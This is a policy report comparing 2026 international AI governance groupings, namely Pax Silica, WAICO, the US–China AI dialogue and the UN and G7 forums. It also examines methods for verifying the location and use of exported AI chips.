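Different rules can be useful while nobody knows which ones work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares several sets of rules for advanced AI and finds that many share basic parts, such as incident reporting, but differ in the details. New York's law sets a single deadline for reporting incidents, while California's law and the EU's code of practice set deadlines that depend on the incident's severity. The New York and California laws cover only developers, whereas a failed earlier California bill would also have covered compute providers and auditors. After a few years, regulators could compare which deadlines produced useful reports and which mostly produced paperwork. A single global rule adopted in 2026 would have made that comparison impossible and might have kept a poor threshold in place for a long time.

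*Trust AI Regulation?* suggests modelling regulatory blocs as loosely connected islands that compete, with successful practices spreading between them. That works only if success means safer AI, because governments that judge one another's rules by how much investment they attract could end up copying the laxest. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) raises this problem on a smaller scale. The Act provides for sandboxes, in which developers try out systems under a regulator's supervision, and each EU country may run its own differently. Developers may then choose the one they think is least strict, so the paper calls for national authorities to coordinate.

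Experiments also work better for risks that stay mostly within one country. If Japan's voluntary guidelines lead to more faulty customer-service agents, the harm falls mostly on Japan, and other countries can learn from it. But if a lightly regulated developer releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, everyone is at risk, including people in countries with strict rules.

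## What do the American-led and Chinese-led groupings offer?

Neither of the two new international groupings on AI places a safety duty on developers of advanced models. Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, mainly aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China and 28 other countries founded in July 2026, mainly offers developing countries training and cooperation. Joining Pax Silica doesn't seem to make it easier to buy American chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats license applications for Qatar, a Pax Silica member, the same way as those for Oman, a WAICO member.

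### What Pax Silica's members promise

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The text, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints, covers most of what AI needs:

- On chips and compute, members will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.
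- On datacenters, they "seek" to build and use only facilities and networks that are free from the control of countries "of concern".
- On energy and minerals, they encourage joint projects, without naming any amounts.
- On sensitive technology, they "understand the importance" of coordinating how they enforce their own rules.

The declaration is not binding, and it has no deadlines, budget or procedure for dealing with a member that ignores it. If Singapore let Huawei run a datacenter, its partners could complain, but Singapore would not have broken a treaty.

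The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as a reversal of the Diffusion Rule, because it promises partners access and attaches no license requirement. However, BIS's requirements still apply to members, and the declaration gives nobody a right to chips or models. The declaration lists frontier models among the technologies on which members should work together. Yet The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reports that in June 2026, the month of the second Pax Silica summit, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

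Pax Silica has grown quickly. Germany, India, Argentina, Kazakhstan, Qatar and the UAE have joined, and the European Commission signed for the EU in June. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The difference is probably Taiwan, which attended the launch as a guest. Bean notes complaints that the group is unfocused, centered on the United States and missing important countries such as Canada and Mexico, but he still thinks it is the best-placed grouping of its kind.

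Its first projects are mostly about trade and industry. Pax Pass would speed up approved shipments of AI goods through Panama. Another project is a 4,000-acre industrial hub in the Philippines, the first site that members would develop. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) describes controversy over possible environmental damage and the displacement of farming and fishing communities. In November the Philippines had still not signed the framework agreement for the project, although The National had listed the country as a member in June.

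In a proposal closer to governance, the UAE wants other members to consider G42's planned system for tracking the location, control and use of American chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, ten members signed a second text: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The text defines what members say they will protect. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces it in full.

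"Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage, or whose misuse could seriously threaten members' security. "Critical infrastructure" includes the ports, communications and energy systems on which the supply chain depends. These definitions are broad enough to cover both chipmaking machines and model weights. But the declaration contains no common control list, so each government still decides what needs a license.

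The ten also resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, covering pro-innovation policy, the use of super intelligence in key sectors, supply chains, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and the security and resilience of super intelligence. The last group could address the dangers of advanced models if its members wanted to. They may first have to agree on a definition, since some participants use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, according to a footnote.

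### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership (AI Opportunity Statement). Signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica. Bahrain, for example, has signed the statement but not joined the group. Press reports sometimes mix up the two lists and say that Pax Silica has 35 members.

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is about regulation and investment, whereas the declaration is about supply chains and preventing unwanted access to technology. The statement's signatories support "pro-growth" regulation, encourage investment in datacenters and want to widen access to compute. They will also explore exporting their AI technology together. The statement does not mention export controls or countries of concern.

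MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That is a little stronger than the text, in which signatories state only what they "support" and "aim" to do. Japan signed in June, and five months later its AI strategy panel proposed the country's first penalties for AI companies. The declaration could still matter politically, because companies that oppose a new safety law can now cite their government's promise to promote growth. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said at the summit that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction.

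### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, the commercial side of this diplomacy. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, datacenter or cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. They say which countries they want to sell to and what federal help they want. The government can then support selected packages with loans, loan guarantees and diplomacy.

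A package must still comply with export controls, so a consortium selling to Indonesia would still need a license. Packages appeal to buyers because they provide a working system, possibly with American financing, without the buyer having to assemble the parts. They also make the buyer more dependent, because a government that buys its chips, cloud service and models together will find it hard to replace any one of them later.

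Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that, beyond this program, officials have said little about how they would hold a wider coalition together. They argue that a viable strategy needs to be more than "buy America", since AI will also affect jobs, military power and democratic accountability.

### WAICO

China proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said that the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

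Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement a year later, on July 16, 2026. They included China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Kazakhstan. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of that month: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November, 38 countries had signed.

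*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he said afterwards that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI.

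WAICO has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica because a treaty creates it as a body in its own right, though such a treaty need not set rules for how members regulate AI. The Chinese ministry's account gives WAICO's aims and headquarters but mentions no voting rules, budget or powers of inspection. Its internal structure is apparently still open to discussion. At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said that some members liked the idea (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

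It is also unclear whether the agreement is in force. China's legislature approved ratification on November 6, according to Beijing Daily, and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. Three days later, Yicai reported, the ministry was still talking about bringing the organization into operation. The Russian business site Klerk.ru lists November 26 as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian government's decree accepting it. The decree requires Russia's foreign ministry to notify China of the acceptance, according to the Russian news agency Tatar-inform. The date may therefore mark only Russia's approval.

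### Training places, but no promised chips

The most concrete offers at WAICO's launch came from China. President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). He also promised AI application centers with regional bodies such as ASEAN and the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Even if all the training places went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get only about 27 a year on average.

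None of these offers includes a specific amount of compute. Some members want compute; Iran, for example, used the Beijing meeting to call for fair and affordable access to it. China cannot easily give away advanced chips while its own developers wait more than a year for them. It could rent out spare capacity in its western datacenters over the network, which would help both sides. The customers would depend on machines under Chinese jurisdiction, much as customers of American clouds depend on the US government.

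The American side has far more hardware to offer, since Pax Silica includes the main suppliers of chipmaking equipment and South Korea, which has advanced chip factories. But the Pax Silica declaration doesn't promise chips to anyone either. Developing countries that cannot afford a large computing cluster may also find training courses or weather warnings more immediately useful.

### Who has joined what

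The table compares membership in each grouping with the American chip export rules described in earlier sections. A dash means the country is not known to have joined.

| Country | American-led texts | WAICO | License needed for American AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Pax Silica, AI Opportunity Statement | – | Generally no |
| UAE | Pax Silica, AI Opportunity Statement | – | Not for approved recipients |
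| Qatar | Pax Silica, AI Opportunity Statement | – | Yes, with approval presumed |
| Bahrain | AI Opportunity Statement only | – | Yes, with approval presumed |
| Saudi Arabia | – | – | Yes, with approval presumed |
| Oman | – | Member | Yes, with approval presumed |
| Singapore | Pax Silica | – | Yes, case by case |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil | – | Members | Yes, case by case |

Four Gulf states have each made a different choice about these groupings, and BIS presumes approval of export licences for all four. The UAE gets better treatment, but BIS attributed this to the country's help in the war with Iran, its investments and its export controls. Membership might still help a government informally by giving its officials regular access to Helberg and his colleagues.

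Saudi Arabia appears to have stayed out of both groupings. It is missing from The National's list of Pax Silica members and from the San Francisco Declaration, and Middle East AI News names only Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE as Gulf signatories of the June statement. Chinese announcements do not list it among the founders of WAICO. Saudi Arabia already has its own AI agreement with the United States, so it may see little to gain from signing another text.

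Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil joined WAICO before BIS began requiring licenses for all advanced chips going there, but the evidence suggests that Washington was not punishing them for joining. BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason. It also listed Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica that had signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the rule took effect. BIS did not list Serbia, which also helped to found WAICO, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The four Southeast Asian countries on the list had all recently become major importers of AI chips. That explains their selection better than diplomacy does, but it doesn't explain why Brazil was listed.

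Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. A country can join both because neither requires much of its members. Trouble would most likely arise over Pax Silica's aim of keeping datacenters free from the control of countries of concern, for example if a Chinese company offered to build one in Kazakhstan.

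### Is there a safety duty in either grouping?

The American-led texts call for "trustworthy" and "secure" AI, and WAICO's agreement calls for "safe" AI, but governments can interpret these words as they like. Neither grouping is known to have a training-compute threshold, require tests before release or ask for reports of serious incidents. If a developer in Abu Dhabi or Shanghai trained a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, these public commitments would not oblige the developer to warn the other members.

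On the American side, the San Francisco Declaration comes closest to addressing harm from AI models, because it recognizes that misuse of a technology can threaten security. But it mainly aims to keep technology away from hostile actors, and a model can also cause harm while its developer fully controls it. WAICO's promised guidelines could address such harm, but guidelines are normally voluntary, and some of the world's leading developers are in the United States, which is not a WAICO member.

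### Carnegie's proposal for a democratic coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want an informal coalition of democracies that would give more weight to safety. Governments would agree on common rules for transparency, incident reporting and outside testing of major developers. They would also recognize one another's safety tests, so a developer that had passed a test in Britain might not have to repeat it in Japan. Members would approve investments in one another's datacenters faster, and might get preferential access to chips. Washington would negotiate the terms of that access with its allies, whereas it wrote the Diffusion Rule alone.

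The argument for the coalition is partly practical, because American datacenters face power shortages and local opposition, and some foreign customers must keep their data at home. The Gulf alone could not supply the rest of the world. Its states generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 1,900 in India and 4,300 in the United States, and AI datacenters may need hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also worry about Gulf governments' ties to China and interest in using AI for surveillance. They call Pax Silica a good first step but suspect its datacenter plans focus too much on the Gulf.

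The proposed coalition would keep working with the Gulf states while relying on them less, so the objection that it would shut them out is overstated. Still, preferential treatment for democracies would be a poor reward for the UAE after G42's break with Huawei. Large clusters in Abu Dhabi might also fall outside the coalition's safety rules. Members could avoid that by opening the rules on testing and incident reports to any country that hosts a large cluster, whatever they decided about preferential access to chips.

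A more serious worry is that the coalition would deepen the division with China. Chinese critics already describe Pax Silica as a bloc for excluding others, according to NE Global. A coalition that openly aims to outcompete authoritarian states would give Beijing another reason to build its own chip supply and to distrust foreign inspectors.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply, in effect, that a close race is itself dangerous because it tempts everyone to cut corners, whereas democracies with a clear lead would have time to be careful. They also expect authoritarian governments to hide accidents and other bad news, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the leader will use its advantage to improve safety, and no federal law yet requires American developers to do so.

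## What have the US–China talks and the wider forums agreed?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In November President Trump said that he and President Xi would also set "joint guardrails", but gave no details. None of these agreements covers chips or datacenters. More countries take part in the UN's new AI bodies, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and a network of AI testing institutes, but none of these limits or inspects compute either.

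### From Geneva to Washington

American chip export controls hindered earlier talks. At AI safety talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side tied progress to the removal of the controls, according to former Biden officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Later that year Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little else followed.

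AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from public release because hackers could have exploited it, which gave both governments a new reason to talk. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for denying China access. She says they later began to worry that American companies would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese telecoms and logistics systems stayed exposed.

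The May promise had little substance, and officials had to agree on a dialogue again in September. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of national security incidents involving AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion.

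The summit confirmed both the AI dialogue and the incident channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them together as item seven. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains almost the same commitments but calls the subject "super intelligence", a term that Trump said Xi liked. The Chinese text uses "AI", and China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

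Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear how serious an incident must be to warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If a Chinese company's model, running on rented chips in Johor, Malaysia, broke into an American power company's network, China could use the channel to warn Washington, but the published commitment wouldn't oblige it to identify the datacenter. Malaysia, which could order the datacenter's operator to switch the model off, is not part of the arrangement.

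### What happened in Shenzhen

In remarks prepared for a New York audience on November 10, Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would also discuss how to keep human judgment in charge of the technology.

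Exchanging test methods could be useful because China's required chatbot tests focus on unacceptable answers rather than dangerous skills such as hacking. It would also be awkward, since a good test of hacking ability shows what an attacker might try. Bessent did not say which methods either country would share.

Trump and Xi met during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI. Xinhua's account does not mention testing methods, the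 incident channel or chips.

On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. The wording is also so loose that an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is "involved" in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

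Trump announced the "joint guardrails" the same day. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
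|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control (November) | The presidents agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions (Bessent, on television) | Xi said AI must stay under human control; no mention of military use |
| New safeguards (November) | "Joint guardrails" (Trump, to reporters) | Xi called for more communication and coordination on safety risks |
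| Chips and datacenters | Not in the September fact sheet; Trump and Bessent discussed them separately in November | Not mentioned in either month |

The September agreement is the firmer one because the two written accounts of it match closely. In November the Americans described commitments by both presidents, whereas the Chinese readout gives only Xi's view of what the two countries should do. These accounts do not contradict each other, but if China later used AI in a way that Washington thought broke the military understanding, American officials would have no shared text to cite.

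Trump and Bessent did talk about compute after returning home, but as a matter of American policy. Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license and that remote access had been "curtailed". Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none. He also said he would not allow American companies to build datacenters abroad. Taken literally, that would stop them from building in the UAE, where his administration exempted eight of them from chip licensing in July.

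The next chance to put the guardrails in writing is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year.

### The United Nations

Trump is willing to discuss guardrails with Xi, but not with larger groups. At the APEC summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. APEC, whose members include the United States, China and Japan, still made AI governance one of its priorities, as The Standard's *Chinese Foreign Minister hails 'Shenzhen Outlook' as milestone as APEC summit concludes* (2026) reports.

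The UN has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies by resolution 79/325, without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the evidence about AI's risks and benefits. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and others discuss the findings. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, so the understanding Bessent described would be outside their scope.

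All five countries compared here can attend the Dialogue. The United States let the resolution pass, but in February 2026 it and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the panel's members. Governments don't have to change their laws in response to the panel's findings or give the panel data on chips. Gaps in AI capacity are among the Dialogue's subjects, so poorer countries can use it to complain that they lack compute.

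On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His term ends on December 31, so his successor would have to get governments to agree. The call creates no obligation, and a framework with real oversight would need the consent of the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute and opposed even an advisory panel.

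### Smaller groups

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron of France promoted. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk.

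The companies matter more than the countries here because OpenAI and Anthropic develop some of the world's strongest models, and an alert from either could be valuable even if the American government doesn't take part. But the phrase "where appropriate" seems to let a company decide when outsiders may test its models, and the companies that signed were probably the ones most willing to be tested.

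The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which includes the United States and Japan, produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and reporting their limitations. The UAE supports the process through a wider Friends Group, but China and Saudi Arabia are not known to have joined. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, added a reporting framework in which companies answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and SoftBank were among the first to promise to complete it.

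The questionnaire makes it easier to compare companies and to notice when one gives a vague answer. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, and a company can ignore the questionnaire without penalty. The code comes closer than the other texts to addressing compute, because it suggests that developers protect their servers and model weights from theft, but not that they disclose how many chips they have.

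The network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that evaluate advanced models, does more technical work. It was formed in November 2024 by ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Members compare their methods and run joint tests, for example on how AI agents behave in different languages. They have no power to make a developer hand over a model, and the network does not inspect datacenters.

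In the table, a dash means that the country is not known to take part.

| Forum | US | China | Japan | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Duty concerning compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and channel | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Can attend, but opposed the panel | Can attend | Can attend | Can attend | Can attend | None |
| Paris Call | No | No | – | – | – | None known |
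| Hiroshima AI Process | Yes | – | Yes | Friends Group | – | None; the code suggests protecting servers |
| Network of AI institutes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | None |

China could share test methods with the United States under Bessent's plan, but it does not belong to the network in which the United States, Japan and Britain already compare theirs. The Gulf states do not belong to it either, although Abu Dhabi will host some of the largest compute clusters outside the United States and China. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO makes up for their absence.

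### Should chips stay out of the talks?

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the news agency AFP in May that leaving high-end chips to separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere", TAG24 reported. The record since 2024 partly supports his view. Talks in Geneva achieved little when Chinese officials linked AI safety to export controls, but in September 2026, with the controls left out, the two sides agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel within a week.

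Mythos had also made the danger more concrete, and China was less anxious about the controls. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm cited by The Korea Times, expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% this year. (Hutong Research estimates that Nvidia alone had 55% of the AI chip market in 2025, so the downward trend is more reliable than the exact shares.) Kyle Chan of Brookings sees China's growing confidence as the biggest change since 2022. China may therefore have dropped its demand because the demand mattered less, rather than because anyone found a better format for the talks.

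A harder test came in November, when China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the remote-access rule, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) notes. Xi still met Trump days later and called for closer coordination on AI safety. In September, Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, had predicted that Beijing would retaliate strongly against new controls, for instance by further restricting rare earths, according to a South China Morning Post article that The Korea Times republished. Beijing has threatened countermeasures, but the dispute over controls and the talks on AI safety have stayed separate for now.

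The opposing view is that talks that exclude compute don't address the main dispute. Triolo wrote in DigiChina that the central purpose of the May summit was to reaffirm a truce on export controls and rare earths, and that this did not appear to happen. The presidents have since extended the truce, but only until January 2027. The Senate has added the MATCH Act, which would limit allies' sales of chipmaking equipment, to its annual defense bill. If Congress passes the act and China responds by restricting rare earth exports, the AI dialogue could easily be suspended along with everything else.

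Excluding chips also limits what the dialogue can achieve. The two governments can warn each other about a runaway model or compare hacking tests without settling who may buy H200 chips. But to agree on much more, such as a limit on the largest training runs, they would have to discuss how many chips each side has and where they are. China would presumably ask why it should accept such a limit while American rules already restrict its chip supply, and Washington would have to decide whether to offer anything in return.

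Still, negotiating over chips now would probably wreck the modest agreements without producing a larger one. Greer said in September that the United States had excluded export controls that are "national security issues" from the trade talks too. Triolo thinks powerful groups in both countries would punish anything that looked like a concession, because many in Washington want tighter controls and many in Beijing want fewer American chips. Keeping the subjects separate makes sense for an incident channel, which is worth having even between governments that agree on nothing else, but it makes less sense for "joint guardrails" if Trump and Xi mean them to restrain what either country builds.

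## Can states check how chips are used in other countries?

Governments can find most large AI datacenters abroad, but learning who is using the chips is much harder. No method ready today would let a foreign inspector confirm, without the operator's help, what a large cluster is computing. This limits what the "joint guardrails" President Trump announced could cover, because a government is unlikely to restrain its developers if it can't tell whether its counterpart is doing the same.

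### What an agreement would need to check

Suppose the United States and China agreed to notify each other before any training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach it in about 29 days. To check that China was complying, American officials would need to know how many large clusters China had, where they were, who was using each one, and whether the users were training a model or running a finished one. Chinese officials would need the same information about many more American clusters.

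*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, separates checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. An agreement on training would also require a count of chips, since a country could declare one cluster honestly and hide another. A rule that only keeps chips out of certain countries is easier to check because it depends on location alone.

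Chip use is especially hard to check in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says that buyers can redirect chips after import, shell companies can hide who benefits, and Chinese policy deliberately mixes civilian and military work. An American official could count the H200 chips in a Chinese company's datacenter and still not know whether the Chinese air force was one of the company's customers.

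### Counting chips and finding clusters

A chip registry would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in a similar way. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometers in 2023, so a registry could start with a short list of sources. If the factories had shipped a million chips and owners could account for only 950,000, inspectors would know that 50,000 were missing but not where they had gone.

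The United States could build part of a registry alone. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. The registry would cover these future movements, but it would start without the hundreds of thousands of chips that, by Epoch AI's estimate, smugglers had already taken into China.

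Electricity use and satellite images can reveal undeclared clusters, and infrared cameras can detect a large datacenter's heat from a distance. These methods work best for the biggest sites. Training BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day according to Ansari, or 150 kilowatts on average. By comparison, OpenAI's Texas datacenter has more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity. But a power reading does not show whether a site is training AI or running a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

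### How a location check works

GPS is a poor way to locate an AI chip, because the signals are too weak to get through a datacenter's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Most proposals time a message instead. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, then sends it back. The server uses the signature to identify the chip and the delay to calculate the farthest away it could be.

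Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. If the reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal spent at most 1 millisecond going each way, so the chip is within 300 km. Light is slower in optical fiber, at about 200 km per millisecond, so the limit is 200 km if the signal traveled in fiber all the way. A cautious inspector would use the larger figure unless the route was certain. In general:

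maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − guaranteed processing time) ÷ 2

The server can measure only the total delay, which includes the time the chip takes to produce its signature. If that takes 1 millisecond, the reply arrives after 3 milliseconds instead of 2, and the limit on the chip's distance grows from 300 km to 450 km. The inspector can subtract that millisecond only if nobody could have produced the signature faster. Otherwise, a more distant chip could sign more quickly, leaving the signal more time to travel.

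| Round trip | Processing time the inspector can safely subtract | Limit at the speed of light | Limit in fiber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 0 ms | 300 km | 200 km |
| 3 ms | 0 ms | 450 km | 300 km |
| 3 ms | 1 ms | 300 km | 200 km |

Network equipment and winding cable routes add more delay, which further loosens the limit on how far away the chip could be. All these delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is, so a slow reply is inconclusive, but a fast one is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has copied its key.

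The check therefore can't place a chip in a particular building, but it can often show that the chip is not in China. Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a signal would need about 13 milliseconds to get there and back. Any chip that answers a Singapore server faster than that is not in China, and chips in a Johor datacenter should easily do so. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the city within roughly 0.9 milliseconds, and producing the signature alone might take longer than that.

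IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that software-based location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Ansari estimates that it would need several dozen trusted servers. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most careful recent assessment. It concludes that timed messages, backed by physical inspections, are the most robust and feasible approach, but calls the cost "non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. The main benefit would be leads for investigators, since a chip that stops responding may be broken, switched off or moved to China, and someone has to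 check in person to find out which.

CSET also wants a single body to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the servers. Under American law, BIS could certify that third party. In an agreement with China, both governments would have to trust whoever ran the servers.

A location check would have helped in one recent case. Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai datacenter, and their maker, Gigabyte, confirmed shipping them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. But the check would not have caught a Chinese company renting the same servers in Malaysia, because the chips would have been where they were supposed to be.

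### Who is using the chips, and for what

An operator's billing records already show which chips each customer rents, for how many hours, and how the chips are connected. The American remote-access rule and G42's security arrangements in Abu Dhabi both rely on such records. These records are less useful when a developer runs its own datacenter, because the company being inspected is then the one keeping them.

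The same data can give a rough idea of what the chips are being used for. Ansari cites software that used signs such as power draw and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But researchers tested it on ordinary workloads, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who are trying to disguise theirs, as a government breaking an agreement would.

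Inspectors can visit a datacenter, count the chips and check them against a registry. This needs no new technology, but it is labor-intensive, shows only what is there at the time of the visit and requires the host's consent. Inspection treaties have ways of handling consent and short-notice visits, but inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at them.

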